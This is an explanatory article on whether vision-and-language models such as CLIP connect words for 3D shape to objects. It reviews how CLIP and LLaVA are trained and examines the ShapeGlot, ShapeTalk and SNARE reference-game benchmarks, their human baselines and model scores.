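# Do vision-and-language models understand words for the 3D shape of objects?

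## What does it mean for a model to connect words with 3D shape?

Vision-and-language models are trained on images paired with text, mostly pictures posted on the internet with captions or short descriptions. Some score how well a text fits an image, and others answer questions about images. These models are good at naming objects and colours, but it is much less clear whether they connect words like "curved", "slatted" or "with a wide handle" to an object's 3D shape. This matters in robotics because a robot that fetches household objects has to act on such phrases, often while viewing the objects from angles that photographers rarely choose.

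Grounding is the link between a word and the thing or property it describes. A referring expression is a phrase meant to single out one object among several. The target is the object the phrase describes, and a distractor is a similar object beside the target.

### How CLIP scores a phrase against an image

Much of the work on shape words starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and image and text embeddings have the same length. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

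To compare an image embedding $v$ with a text embedding $t$, CLIP uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Training runs on batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. Each batch gives a table of similarities $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and text $j$, with the matching pairs on the diagonal, and the training adjusts both encoders to lower the contrastive loss:

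$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ out of all the texts in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. Training also adjusts the temperature $\tau$, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. At $\tau$ = 0.01, a difference of 0.01 in similarity changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

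A detail of shape, like any other detail, lowers this loss only if it helps to tell one caption from the other 32,767. For a photograph captioned "blue mug with a wide handle", the words "blue mug" probably rule out nearly everything else in the batch, so learning what a wide handle looks like would lower the loss very little. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that several research groups blame CLIP's failures on the ease of this matching task and add near-miss examples to each batch to make it harder.

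Once trained, CLIP can choose between two objects zero-shot, meaning without any training on that task. One embeds the phrase and a picture of each candidate, and takes the candidate with the higher similarity:

$$\hat{O}=\arg\max_{O\in\{A,B\}} s(v_O,t)$$

*Language Grounding with 3D Objects* (Thomason, Shridhar and colleagues, 2021) used this rule as a baseline for SNARE, its test of choosing which of two 3D objects a phrase describes. The rule always returns A or B, never "cannot tell".

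### Models that answer in words

Chat assistants that accept pictures need more than a score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, describe a simple way to get it in their model LLaVA. CLIP's image encoder $g$ turns the picture $X_v$ into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v=g(X_v)$. A matrix $W$ then converts each of them to the length of the vectors that a language model uses for words:

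$$H_v=W\cdot Z_v$$

The language model takes in these converted vectors together with the question $X_q$, and produces the answer $X_a$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(X_a\mid X_v,X_q)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid X_v,X_q,x_{<i})$$

Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained $W$ and the language model on 158,000 question-and-answer samples. They kept CLIP's encoder frozen throughout, so later training could not recover any detail of shape missing from its output. A text-only GPT-4 wrote the question-and-answer samples from captions and from boxes marking the objects' locations, without access to the images. If neither the caption nor the box reflected a handle's width, GPT-4 had no basis for a question about it.

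Later developers relaxed parts of this recipe. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL's developers first gave the encoder CLIP-style training, then trained all the parts together. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, also passes image vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model to preserve more low-level visual detail (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*).

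Compressing an image can remove detail about an object's shape. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 vectors. Each vector covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A mug a quarter as wide as the image would be four squares across, and its handle perhaps one.

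A model does not need a pretrained CLIP-type encoder. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cite Kimi K3, whose developers trained the encoder from scratch along with the language model, and other models that have no separate encoder. In their own controlled comparison, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute, while models without an encoder did worse on questions about images. They did not score shape words separately. All of their models learned from captions that another vision-and-language model had written for web images, so training without CLIP does not by itself add new language about shape.

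### Two mugs and a hidden handle

Suppose two mugs are on a table in front of a robot's camera, and someone asks for "the mug with the wide handle". One mug's handle is in full view, but the other's points away from the camera and is hidden behind the mug. Thomason and colleagues open their paper with a similar request.

To choose for the right reason, a model first has to attach "wide" to the handle and not to the mug. CLIP does this unreliably. Its image-text score often works as if a caption were an unordered set of words, and Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) studied why in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. Such a score could be as high for a wide mug with a narrow handle as for a narrow mug with a wide handle.

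The model then has to find the handle on mug A and judge its width. "Wide" is relative to other handles. A handle turned partly towards the camera also looks narrower than it is, so the model needs at least a rough estimate of how the mug is turned.

Mug B's handle is not visible in its picture, which is not unusual. If a mug is 8 cm across, has a thin handle that sticks out 4 cm, and is seen from far away at table height, its body hides the handle whenever the handle points within 30 degrees of directly away from the viewer. At 30 degrees, the handle's tip, which is 8 cm from the mug's axis, appears 8 × sin 30° = 4 cm to the side of the axis, and this equals the mug's radius. A mug set down at random would therefore have its handle hidden one time in six.

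If mug A's handle is plainly narrow, B is the better choice by elimination, even though B's handle is out of sight. If A's handle is fairly wide, B's might still be wider, and the only sound way to choose is to turn B or move the camera. CLIP's rule instead gives each mug a score, such as 0.28 for A and 0.26 for B, and picks the higher one. A may score higher only because its handle is visible, in which case it would be chosen even if the handle were narrow. A model that answers in words could at least reply that it needs another view.

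### What captions and photographs leave out

People who caption pictures leave out most of what a viewer can see or take for granted. Kamath and colleagues call this reporting bias and measured it in LAION, a public collection of billions of web images with their captions. The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions, while all expressions for spatial relations combined, such as "left of" or "under", accurately describe the picture in about 0.1%. The study covered spatial relations, counting, negation and time, but not shape words, so it applies to shape only by analogy.

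Thomason and colleagues collected more direct evidence by showing paid workers two rotating 3D objects of the same category and asking how to tell them apart. When workers described what the object looks like, 22% of their words were colour words and 5% were shape words. When they described it as if blindfolded, colour words fell to 1% and shape words rose to 14%. This suggests that people have words for shape but use colour words more often when they can.

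Trained models show signs of the same imbalance. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) mapped which parts of an image drive CLIP's match with a word. The maps picked out the right object best for colour words, followed by shape and material words, and worst for size and location words. "Wide" describes relative size, so it probably belongs nearer the bottom of that ranking. *LatentLens* (2026) looked up the words closest to the image vectors inside ten models that answer in words, and found that 3 to 6% were colour words and under 1% were shape words. This is weaker evidence, since shape words are probably also rarer in ordinary text. The effect of colour is easier to see in CLIP's answers. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a yellow eggplant shifted CLIP's answer towards "lemon", and changing objects' colours lowered its accuracy by 30 points.

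Vision-and-language models can use shape to recognize objects. Researchers test this by painting the surface texture of one object onto the shape of another and checking which of the two a model names. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), most vision-and-language models named the object that matched the shape. But a model that uses an outline to arrive at the word "cat" is naming a category. The mug request depends on words for the shape itself, and a model can be good at naming categories from shape without having learned much about those words.

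People prefer certain "canonical" views of an object, and photographs online tend to show those views. In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss (2012) took twelve categories from a classic experiment, downloaded 100 to 400 Google results for each and sorted them by hand. In 11 of the 12, the most common view online was the one people had rated best in the laboratory. They then extended the search to hundreds of categories, mostly mammals, and for more than 60% of these the favoured view was from the side or the front, which hides much of the 3D structure. Thomason and colleagues similarly report that online pictures of mugs nearly always show the handle.

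Models trained on such pictures do worse when objects are seen from other sides. *Objaverse* (2022) rendered 3D objects in twelve random orientations, and CLIP models named an object correctly from a random orientation far less often than from at least one of the twelve. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because twelve tries give a model more chances to guess correctly. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) found the largest drops in performance for "accidental" views, where a small movement of the camera would change the picture a lot. In one of its classification tests, CLIP scored 89.6% on ordinary views, 74.0% on unusual ones and 63.2% on accidental ones.

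It is unclear how much of this problem more or better pictures and captions could fix. Model size alone made little difference on the spatial words that Kamath and colleagues tested. Five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scored between 26.0% and 30.6% on a choice among four spatial relations, where guessing gives 25% and people score 100%. Yet Qwen2-VL 7B, a 2024 model that answers in words, scored 98.3% on the same test. Targeted data also seems to help with viewpoint. In *Omniview-Tuning* (2024), further training on many views of the same objects raised the scores of CLIP-type models on unusual views by 9 to 16.6 points.

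Developers have started changing their training data to fill these gaps. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team had a model rewrite web captions in more detail, and added pictures that pair a phrase with a 3D box around the object it describes. The box records the object's position, size and orientation, but not details of its shape, such as whether its handle is wide.

### Four abilities that go by one name

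When someone claims that a model "understands 3D shape", the claim can refer to any of four abilities. With the mugs, they look like this:

- Choosing the right object: picking A or B when given the phrase.
- Recognising an object from another side: matching mug B, seen from the back, to a picture of it with the handle in view.
- Finding a named part: marking the region of the picture that is the handle.
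- Reporting exact structure or rotation: stating that the handle is 3 cm wide and joins the body at two points, or that the mug has turned by 30 degrees since the last picture.

Choosing is the easiest to test and the easiest to get right for a poor reason. Guessing gives 50% on average. If a model can decide a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its expected score is $k+(1-k)/2$, so a model that can decide only 40% of them should score about 70%. It may decide those pairs without using the handle, since mugs with wide handles may also tend to be large or a certain colour, and any such difference is enough to rank A above B. A model can also choose correctly by elimination, as with mug B, without assessing the part in question.

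A choice between two objects also carries at most one bit of information, while reporting a rotation to the nearest 15 degrees means picking one of 24 values, or about 4.6 bits. A model can succeed at a coarse judgement and still fail at the fine one. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that the models it examined could reliably tell whether an object had turned, but their answers about how far carried little information. People also find the exact angle hard and get it right 56.5% of the time, though their errors are mostly close to the true value.

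A wrong choice is also inconclusive. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, and that a simple linear adjustment to the text embedding made more of that information available to the image-text score. Similarly, a model might encode the width of a handle and still pick the wrong mug. Some researchers therefore bypass the model's answers and use a probe, a small model trained to read a property directly from another model's internal vectors.

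## How do researchers test whether a model understands words for shape?

Most tests of shape words measure the first of these abilities, choosing the right object, usually with a reference game. Two people see the same few objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes it, and the listener tries to pick it out. To test a model, researchers make it the listener. They give it the objects and a phrase that a person wrote, and count its answer as correct if it picks the object that person meant.

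This test is more convenient than asking a model to describe objects. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is good, because the researchers know the target in advance. The chance level is also clear, at 50% with two candidates and 33% with three. The speakers can use whatever words they like, so the researchers don't have to decide beforehand which words count as shape words.

The distractors largely determine what people talk about. If a red mug stands next to a blue one, the speaker will probably say "the red one", which is useless for studying shape. If both mugs are white and equally tall, the speaker has to mention something else, perhaps the handle. The drawback is that a phrase only has to distinguish an object from the others present. "The one with thinner legs" can single out one chair from a pair but become ambiguous when someone adds a third.

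Researchers still use the game with recent models. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) has models describe and identify 12 baskets that differ in features such as shape, handles and texture. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) uses 12 tangrams, which are abstract figures made from flat pieces. Its comparison with humans is unusually fair because 392 people who had not played the original games read the players' messages and chose a figure, which is much closer to a model's situation than playing live.

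### ShapeGlot: chairs without colour

In *Shapeglot*, Achlioptas, Fan and colleagues (2019) designed a game in which players had little except shape to describe. They started with about 7,000 chairs from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D computer models, and rendered them without texture, in a single colour and from the same viewpoint. They showed the chairs in groups of three to pairs of online workers, and shuffled the positions separately for each player so that "the one on the left" would not help. Each chair in a group took a turn as the target. The resulting dataset has 78,789 utterances covering 4,511 chairs in 4,054 groups, or about 19 utterances per group.

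Achlioptas and colleagues found similar chairs using a point-cloud autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of points on an object's surface into a short vector and then reconstructs the points from it. Objects with similar shapes therefore tend to get similar vectors. For each chosen chair, the researchers formed a "hard" group with the two chairs whose vectors were nearest and an "easy" group with two whose vectors were fairly far away.

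Speakers used 8.4 words on average in hard groups and 6.1 in easy ones. In easy groups, a phrase like "the rocking chair" was often enough, while in hard groups speakers used phrases like "thinner legs but without armrests". Human listeners found the target 94.2% of the time in hard groups and 97.2% in easy ones. Across the dataset, 78% of the utterances named a part, such as the back, legs, seat or arms.

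Achlioptas and colleagues then trained neural listeners on these utterances. A listener starts from a vector that represents one chair $o_i$, reads the utterance $U$ word by word, and outputs a score $L(o_i,U)$ for how well the two fit. It does this for each of the three chairs and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(o_i\mid U)=\frac{e^{L(o_i,U)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}e^{L(o_j,U)}}$$

Training raises the probability of the target. The chair's vector came from the point-cloud autoencoder, from an image network, or from both. The image network had been trained on photographs with category labels, not on captions like CLIP. So the listeners learned to connect words with shapes from the game itself. Their scores indicate what a model can learn from tens of thousands of utterances about shape, but little about what it can learn from web captions.

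The table gives the accuracy of the listeners that also learned to weight the words in an utterance by importance. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| What the listener received | New speakers, familiar chairs | New speakers, new target chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Point cloud | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Image | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| Both | 83.7% | 79.6% |

The best listener scored 79.6% on new chairs overall, with 88.8% in easy groups, where the chairs were clearly different, and 69.9% in hard groups, where they were similar. It trailed people by about 8 points in the easy groups and 24 in the hard ones. Human listeners had some advantage because they could ask the speaker a question before choosing, but I doubt that this explains much of the 24-point gap, since they had the same advantage in easy groups.

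Images were much more useful to the listeners than point clouds, but this does not mean that 3D data is a poor source of information about shape. Achlioptas and colleagues point out that each cloud had only 2,048 points, which loses fine detail, and that the image network had already been trained on a large photo collection. Their choice of distractors probably hurt the point-cloud listener too. They picked the chairs in hard groups because an autoencoder gave them similar vectors, and the point-cloud listener had to tell those chairs apart using vectors from the same kind of autoencoder. Adding point clouds to images still raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

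### What happens when the named part is missing

A listener could do well in this game without connecting "legs" to the legs of a chair. It might have learned, for example, that people say "thin legs" about chairs that look light overall. To check for this, Achlioptas and colleagues took test utterances that mention exactly one part and edited the pictures of all three chairs. In some pictures they removed one part, and in others they removed everything except one part. The part was either the one in the utterance or another one that they chose at random. These are the results for the listener that received only images, which scored 77.4% with intact chairs:

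| Edit to all three chairs | Part named in the utterance | Another part |
|---|---|---|
| Remove this part | 42.8% | 67.0% |
| Keep only this part | 66.8% | 38.8% |

Removing the named part lowered the listener's accuracy by 34.6 points, to not far above the 33.3% chance level. Removing another part lowered it by 10.4 points. Any edit should reduce accuracy somewhat, since the listener had never trained on chairs with missing pieces, but that applies in both cases. The listener evidently relied on the part the speaker had mentioned, even though it had never been given the locations of the parts. PartGlot, a later system, used the same kind of game to learn to locate parts.

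The test is less conclusive about whether the listener attached each adjective to the right noun. If only the legs are left in the picture, a listener that ignores the word "legs" and looks for anything thin will also do well. Speakers mention the part that differs, so removing that part may make the three chairs look nearly the same to anyone. A more direct test would leave the chairs intact and check whether the listener changes its choice when "thin legs" becomes "thin back".

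Achlioptas and colleagues also found that they could blank out up to half of an utterance without much loss of accuracy, as long as they removed words that the listener gave little weight. Nouns received the most weight, and adjectives received more in hard groups than in easy ones. This makes sense because three similar chairs all have legs and a seat, so an adjective is needed to tell them apart. The listeners also transferred to lamps and to photographs from furniture catalogues. Transfer to new categories worked best when the utterance contained part words that had appeared in the listener's training data.

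### ShapeTalk: a larger set for editing shapes

*ShapeTalk* (Achlioptas, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to 30 categories. The researchers wanted to let people edit a 3D model with instructions such as "make its legs thinner". This takes more than a phrase that singles out the target, so they asked annotators to list several differences between two objects, starting with the most obvious. The dataset has 536,596 utterances about 36,391 shapes, or about seven utterances for each of its 73,799 pairs. *Prox-E* (2026) uses 200 hard pairs each of chairs, tables and lamps from *ShapeTalk* to test a method for editing shapes.

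In ShapeTalk, too, most utterances (80%) mention a part, while 36% contain a word for size or proportion, such as "long", and 25% contain a geometric word, such as "triangular". A CLIP model without further training chose the right object 53.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A listener trained on vectors from a large OpenCLIP model reached 75.5%. The two figures come from different CLIP models, so the difference does not isolate the effect of training. It does suggest that such vectors hold more information about shape than a direct comparison of image and text reveals.

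### How SNARE was put together

ShapeGlot tests shape words without help from colour, but it covers only one category, so it is far from the variety of objects in a real kitchen. For SNARE, Thomason and colleagues used 7,881 objects from 262 categories and kept their colours and textures. They took the objects from ShapeNetSem, a part of ShapeNet with extra information about each object, and used only those that another team had already used to simulate robot grasping. Each target has one similar distractor from the same category, so the category name alone is never enough to identify the target.

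The rotating displays let annotators mention details that a single picture would hide. Annotators were asked for the object's name, shape and colour in visual descriptions, and for its shape and parts in blindfolded descriptions. *Voxel-informed Language Grounding* (Corona, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives "classic armchair with white seat" as an example of a visual description and "oval back and vertical legs" as an example of a blindfolded one.

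The blindfolded prompt nearly eliminated colour words, as intended, but even then only 14% of the words are shape words. Many of the others are presumably names of parts, and a phrase can convey a lot about shape just by saying that an object has a lid or armrests. A model's score on the blindfolded phrases therefore covers different skills, such as detecting a lid and judging how wide a handle is.

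A model gets eight still images, taken at 45-degree steps around the object, instead of the rotating display. In the earlier example, the mug's body hid its thin handle over a 60-degree range of directions. At most two of the eight views can fall in that range, so at least six would show the handle. SNARE thus gives a model most of what it needs to see, provided that the model can use several images together.

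Thomason and colleagues divided the data by category, so that no category appears in more than one part:

| Part of SNARE | Categories | Objects | Referring expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 207 | 6,153 | 39,104 |
| Validation | 7 | 371 | 2,304 |
| Test | 48 | 1,357 | 8,751 |
| Total | 262 | 7,881 | 50,159 |

This division is stricter than ShapeGlot's, where the new objects were still chairs. A model that has learned about handles from mugs in the training set may have to apply the word to a different kind of object in the test. However, the categories are new only with respect to SNARE, and CLIP was probably trained on web pictures of most of them. The validation set, which researchers use to tune their models, has just seven categories, so a good result there may depend partly on those particular objects.

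### What the human score measures

Thomason and colleagues also had people check the expressions. Two people voted on which object an expression described, and if they disagreed, a third person decided. When the vote went to the wrong object, the team replaced the expression. The "majority" human score is therefore 100% by construction and doesn't measure how hard the task is.

The "unanimous" score, the share of expressions for which all the voters picked the target, is more useful. It is 91.2% on the test set, with 93.4% for visual descriptions and 88.9% for blindfolded ones. Mitra, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Which One?*, treat this score as an upper bound for models, but it measures agreement between people. A model could exceed it because the model answers only once per expression, while the unanimous score counts an expression as a failure even if one of its first two voters was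 right.

A fairer comparison is the accuracy of a single vote. If the first two voters agreed, both were right, since otherwise the team would have replaced the expression. If they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. With a unanimous score $U$, the accuracy of the first two votes is therefore

$$U+\frac{1-U}{2}=\frac{1+U}{2}=\frac{1+0.912}{2}\approx 0.956$$

or about 96%. This is the author's own calculation from the published score, not a result that Thomason and colleagues report. The same formula gives about 97% for visual descriptions and 94% for blindfolded ones. It also makes the models look worse: the best test score that Sun, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Domain Adaptation for Language Grounding with 3D Objects*, list is 81.9%, which is 9 points below the unanimous score but 14 below the accuracy per vote.

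The 96% overestimates how well people understand such phrases, because the same votes measured accuracy and decided which expressions to keep. The size of the overestimate depends on the expressions that the team threw out. If all expressions were equally hard and the votes were independent, an accuracy of about 95% before filtering would produce the published 91.2%, and the filtering would hardly matter.

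But suppose that three quarters of the original expressions were clear, with voters right 99% of the time, and that the rest were so vague that voters could only guess. Before filtering, voters would have been right only 87% of the time. Half of the vague expressions would pass the filter by luck, and the unanimous score would again be 91.2%. The recorded votes on the remaining expressions would still be 96% correct. New voters would get only about 92% of these expressions right, because one in seven would still be vague.

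The published score is consistent with both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show the final expressions to people who had no part in selecting them. Until then, the 96% is best read as people's accuracy on expressions that were kept only if people understood them.

### What a choice between two renderings leaves open

SNARE has only one distractor per target, so its scores don't determine how often a model would pick the right object from a larger group, such as six mugs that a robot might face in a kitchen. Suppose a model prefers the target to any one similar mug 82% of the time. Its accuracy with all six mugs could be 37%, if its errors with different mugs were independent, or still 82%, if it always failed on the same phrases regardless of which mugs were beside the target.

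Accuracy fell as Mitra and colleagues added more distractors to SNARE. They had to draw the extra objects at random, often from other categories, because the original phrase might not distinguish the target from a third object of the same kind. The experiment therefore does not recreate the choice among six mugs. They also trained each version only once, which makes the results noisy.

The images are also synthetic. Each one shows a 3D computer model of one object, with nothing in front of it and no poor lighting or camera blur. Thomason and colleagues also tested their models on a robot, but the standard scores come from the rendered images. Sun and colleagues later collected 2,876 more expressions with SNARE's procedure and placed the objects in a physics simulator, which is closer to a robot's task, though its images are still not photographs.

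Finally, a model can score well without working out an object's 3D shape. An "oval back" is visible in a single picture from the front, and a white seat is white from almost any side. The model that Sun and colleagues built scored 83.8% with a single view and 86.8% with several, so one picture is evidently enough for many of the phrases. Other phrases need more, such as "the swivel chair with 6 wheels", an example from Corona and colleagues, where a model has to combine several images without counting the same wheel twice. SNARE labels its phrases as visual or blindfolded, but not by how many views they require, and its overall score combines phrases that need one view with phrases that need several.

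## How far below people do the models score?

The best published SNARE score is 9 points below the unanimous human score, and roughly three quarters of that gap comes from the blindfolded phrases. The table gives test-set accuracy for models that received views from all around each object. The DA4LG row comes from Sun and colleagues, who built that model, and the other results come from Thomason and colleagues.

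| | Visual | Blindfolded | Overall | Drop from visual to blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 80.0% | 61.4% | 70.9% | 18.6 |
| ViLBERT | 80.2% | 73.0% | 76.6% | 7.2 |
| MATCH | 83.9% | 68.7% | 76.5% | 15.2 |
| DA4LG | 88.5% | 75.0% | 81.9% | 13.5 |
| People, unanimous | 93.4% | 88.9% | 91.2% | 4.5 |

CLIP had no training on SNARE and chose the object with the higher similarity to the phrase. The other three models trained on SNARE's training phrases.

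### MATCH: a small network on top of CLIP

MATCH starts from the same CLIP vectors as the zero-shot test but replaces the similarity formula with a small trained network. CLIP turns each of the eight views, and the phrase, into a vector of 512 numbers. MATCH merges the eight view vectors into one by keeping the largest value at each position. It then joins the result to the phrase vector $t$, which gives 1,024 numbers, and a network of a few layers reduces these to 512, then 256, then a single score:

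$$s(O,t)=\mathrm{MLP}\left(\left[\max_i v_{O,i}\,;\,t\right]\right)$$

The same network scores both objects, and MATCH picks the one with the higher score. Training adjusts only this network, while CLIP stays frozen. MATCH's gains of 3.9 points on visual phrases and 7.3 on blindfolded ones therefore came from information already in CLIP's vectors.

Cosine similarity multiplies each position in the text vector only by the same position in the image vector, then adds up the products. A trained network can combine any positions. It can also learn habits of SNARE's annotators that have little to do with shape, so the gain does not come purely from a better understanding of shape words.

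ViLBERT, a model from 2019, processes words and image regions together, whereas CLIP encodes them separately. Thomason and colleagues gave it 14 views of each object, tiled into one picture. Its overall score was nearly the same as MATCH's, but it scored 4.3 points higher on blindfolded phrases and 3.7 lower on visual ones. Joint processing might help with phrases that name parts, but the extra views might also explain the difference. Thomason and colleagues trained ViLBERT only once because training took so long, while MATCH's score is an average over ten runs.

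Without earlier training on images paired with text, ViLBERT scored 49.0% on the validation set after SNARE training, which is no better than guessing. When it was first trained on web images and their captions, it scored 82.6%, and 76.1% on the blindfolded phrases alone. So captions are evidently useful preparation for learning shape words, even if they contain few of them. Thomason and colleagues attribute the 49.0% to the model having too many parameters for so little data, so the score doesn't show that SNARE's own phrases teach nothing.

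### DA4LG: adapters and two extra tasks

Sun and colleagues started from the observation that CLIP learned from web pictures, which look different from SNARE's renderings. DA4LG therefore uses two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one left as it was and one that can adapt. It works as follows:

1. Both copies encode every view, and CLIP's text encoder encodes the phrase.
2. DA4LG multiplies each vector from the adapted copy by a weight that is higher for views that fit the phrase better.
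3. It merges the views separately for each copy, again by keeping the largest value at each position.
4. It joins the two image vectors to the phrase vector, and a trained network turns them into a score for the object.

The adapted copy changes in a restricted way. An image encoder contains large matrices that determine how much each patch of the picture draws on the others. Sun and colleagues froze these matrices and added a correction to each, made from two thin matrices. For the matrix $W_q$ and an input $v$:

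$$Q=W_q v+A_qB_q v$$

The product $A_qB_q$ is the same size as $W_q$, but $A_q$ and $B_q$ together hold far fewer adjustable numbers. If $W_q$ is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers, while $A_q$ and $B_q$ at rank 4 hold 6,144 in total. This method is called low-rank adaptation. In DA4LG it adds about 0.3 million trainable numbers to the roughly 79 million in the rest of the system.

Besides choosing between two objects, DA4LG trains on two auxiliary tasks that use the same SNARE phrases and objects. The first is a contrastive task like CLIP's. In the second, a frozen language model, GPT-2, has to reproduce the phrase from the object's features. This second task rewards features that capture details the choice between two objects might not need. If the phrase is "oval back and vertical legs" and the back alone settles the choice, the model can ignore the legs when choosing, but GPT-2 still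 has to produce "vertical legs".

Sun and colleagues measured what each task contributed by leaving it out. These scores are from the validation set, which is easier than the test set:

| Training tasks | Visual | Blindfolded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing only | 89.8% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
| Choosing and matching | 91.0% | 79.8% | 85.4% |
| Choosing and reproducing the phrase | 90.9% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
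| All three | 91.8% | 81.8% | 86.8% |

The auxiliary tasks raised accuracy by 7.8 points on blindfolded phrases and by 2.0 on visual ones, without any new pictures or phrases. The adapters mattered less. With the second copy frozen and all three tasks in place, DA4LG still scored 84.9%. When Sun and colleagues let the whole second copy change, the score fell to 80.8%, probably because the copy fitted the training objects too closely.

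### Why blindfolded phrases cost models more

Every model does worse on blindfolded phrases than on visual ones. With all views on the test set, the gap ranges from 7.2 points for ViLBERT to 18.6 for CLIP in Thomason and colleagues' table, a wider range than the 5 to 15% they give in their text.

People's scores drop by 4.5 points, but this figure understates the gap between people and the models. Accuracy per vote is a fairer comparison, and by that measure people drop by only about 2 points, compared with 13.5 for DA4LG.

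Model and human scores can also be put on one scale by estimating the share $k$ of phrases a model can decide, assuming it guesses on the rest. For an accuracy $a$, this is $k=2a-1$. Applying the same conversion to people's accuracy per vote gives back the unanimous score. The results on visual phrases are 60% for CLIP, 77% for DA4LG and 93% for people, and on blindfolded phrases they are 23%, 50% and 89%. By this rough measure, the best model on the list can decide only half of the phrases about shape and parts.

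Vague phrases can explain only a small part of the gap, although people also find blindfolded phrases somewhat harder. Voters disagreed on 11.1% of the blindfolded phrases. If DA4LG got all of those wrong, which is the most favourable assumption for its accuracy on the others, it would still have been right on at most 75.0 / 88.9 = 84% of the phrases on which all voters agreed. If it guessed on the disputed phrases, the figure would be 78%. A few of the undisputed phrases may also be vague, with both voters right by luck, but probably too few to account for this many errors.

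It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from shape words in particular. Blindfolded phrases are longer than visual ones, averaging 4.95 words compared with 3.63, and they read less like captions. They also lack colour words, which are an easy cue for the models. A large drop from visual to blindfolded phrases could therefore mean that a model is good with colour as much as that it is bad with shape. ViLBERT's drop, for example, was 12.9 points on the validation set and only 7.2 on the test set, but the model was no better with shape on the test set. Its visual score was 9.3 points lower there, and its blindfolded score was 3.6 points lower.

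For that reason, the blindfolded score is a better guide than the drop. It shows a real weakness on phrases about shape and parts, but it doesn't show whether words like "oval" and "vertical" cause the errors.

### How much is due to synthetic pictures?

CLIP may do badly on SNARE partly because the renderings differ from the images it was trained on. Training on SNARE should remove at least some of that problem. With this training, MATCH closes 28% of the gap between zero-shot CLIP and the unanimous human score, and DA4LG closes 54%. But training also teaches the models the task and how annotators write, so unfamiliar pictures probably account for less of the gap than these figures suggest. DA4LG's adapters, which are meant specifically to adapt it to the new pictures, added just 1.9 points on the validation set.

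CLIP scored 80.0% on visual phrases with the same pictures, so it can clearly get some information from them. This is another reason to doubt that the renderings are the main problem. The argument is limited, though, because colour survives in a crude rendering, while a thin edge or a shallow curve may not be visible enough for CLIP to detect.

Sun and colleagues also built a simulator test, in which they ran models trained on SNARE on new phrases and differently rendered objects. The objects stood on a worktop in front of a background, and some had fallen over. With several views, CLIP scored 55.4%, MATCH 60.5% and DA4LG 63.9%. These scores are far below the models' SNARE scores, with a drop of 18 points for DA4LG.

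CLIP also lost more than 15 points, though it never trained on SNARE's renderings, so the new pictures or phrases must be harder for all the models. DA4LG's lead over CLIP shrank only from 11.0 to 8.5 points, so most of what it learned carried over and was not specific to the look of SNARE's renderings. Sun and colleagues list no human score for this test, so it is unclear how hard it is for people.

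In the simulator, DA4LG scored 64.0% on visual phrases and 63.8% on blindfolded ones, so the difference almost vanished. Sun and colleagues mention that the simulated objects have detailed geometry but poor surface texture. If this made colours and materials hard to make out, visual phrases would have lost their advantage. That fits the idea that much of the drop on SNARE reflects how much colour helps.

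Tests with photographs would tell us more, but there is very little data from them. When Thomason and colleagues put pairs of real objects in front of a robot's camera, zero-shot CLIP chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%.

### Where are the scores for newer models?

The test's web page, *SNARE Dataset* (Thomason, Shridhar and colleagues, 2021), has a public leaderboard. In March 2026 its top entry was still DA4LG, submitted on 5 February 2024. MAGiC, a 2023 model that compares the two objects from several views, was 0.2 points behind overall and 0.4 points ahead on blindfolded phrases. The two models are effectively tied, because sampling error alone is about 0.4 points on a test of this size, and two submissions of DA4LG made nine days apart differ by a full point.

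Searches in late 2026 found no scores for models from 2025 or 2026 at choosing the described object in SNARE, ShapeGlot or ShapeTalk. The 81.9% is thus the best published result, but it is weak evidence of what a current model would score, because DA4LG is built on a version of CLIP from 2021.

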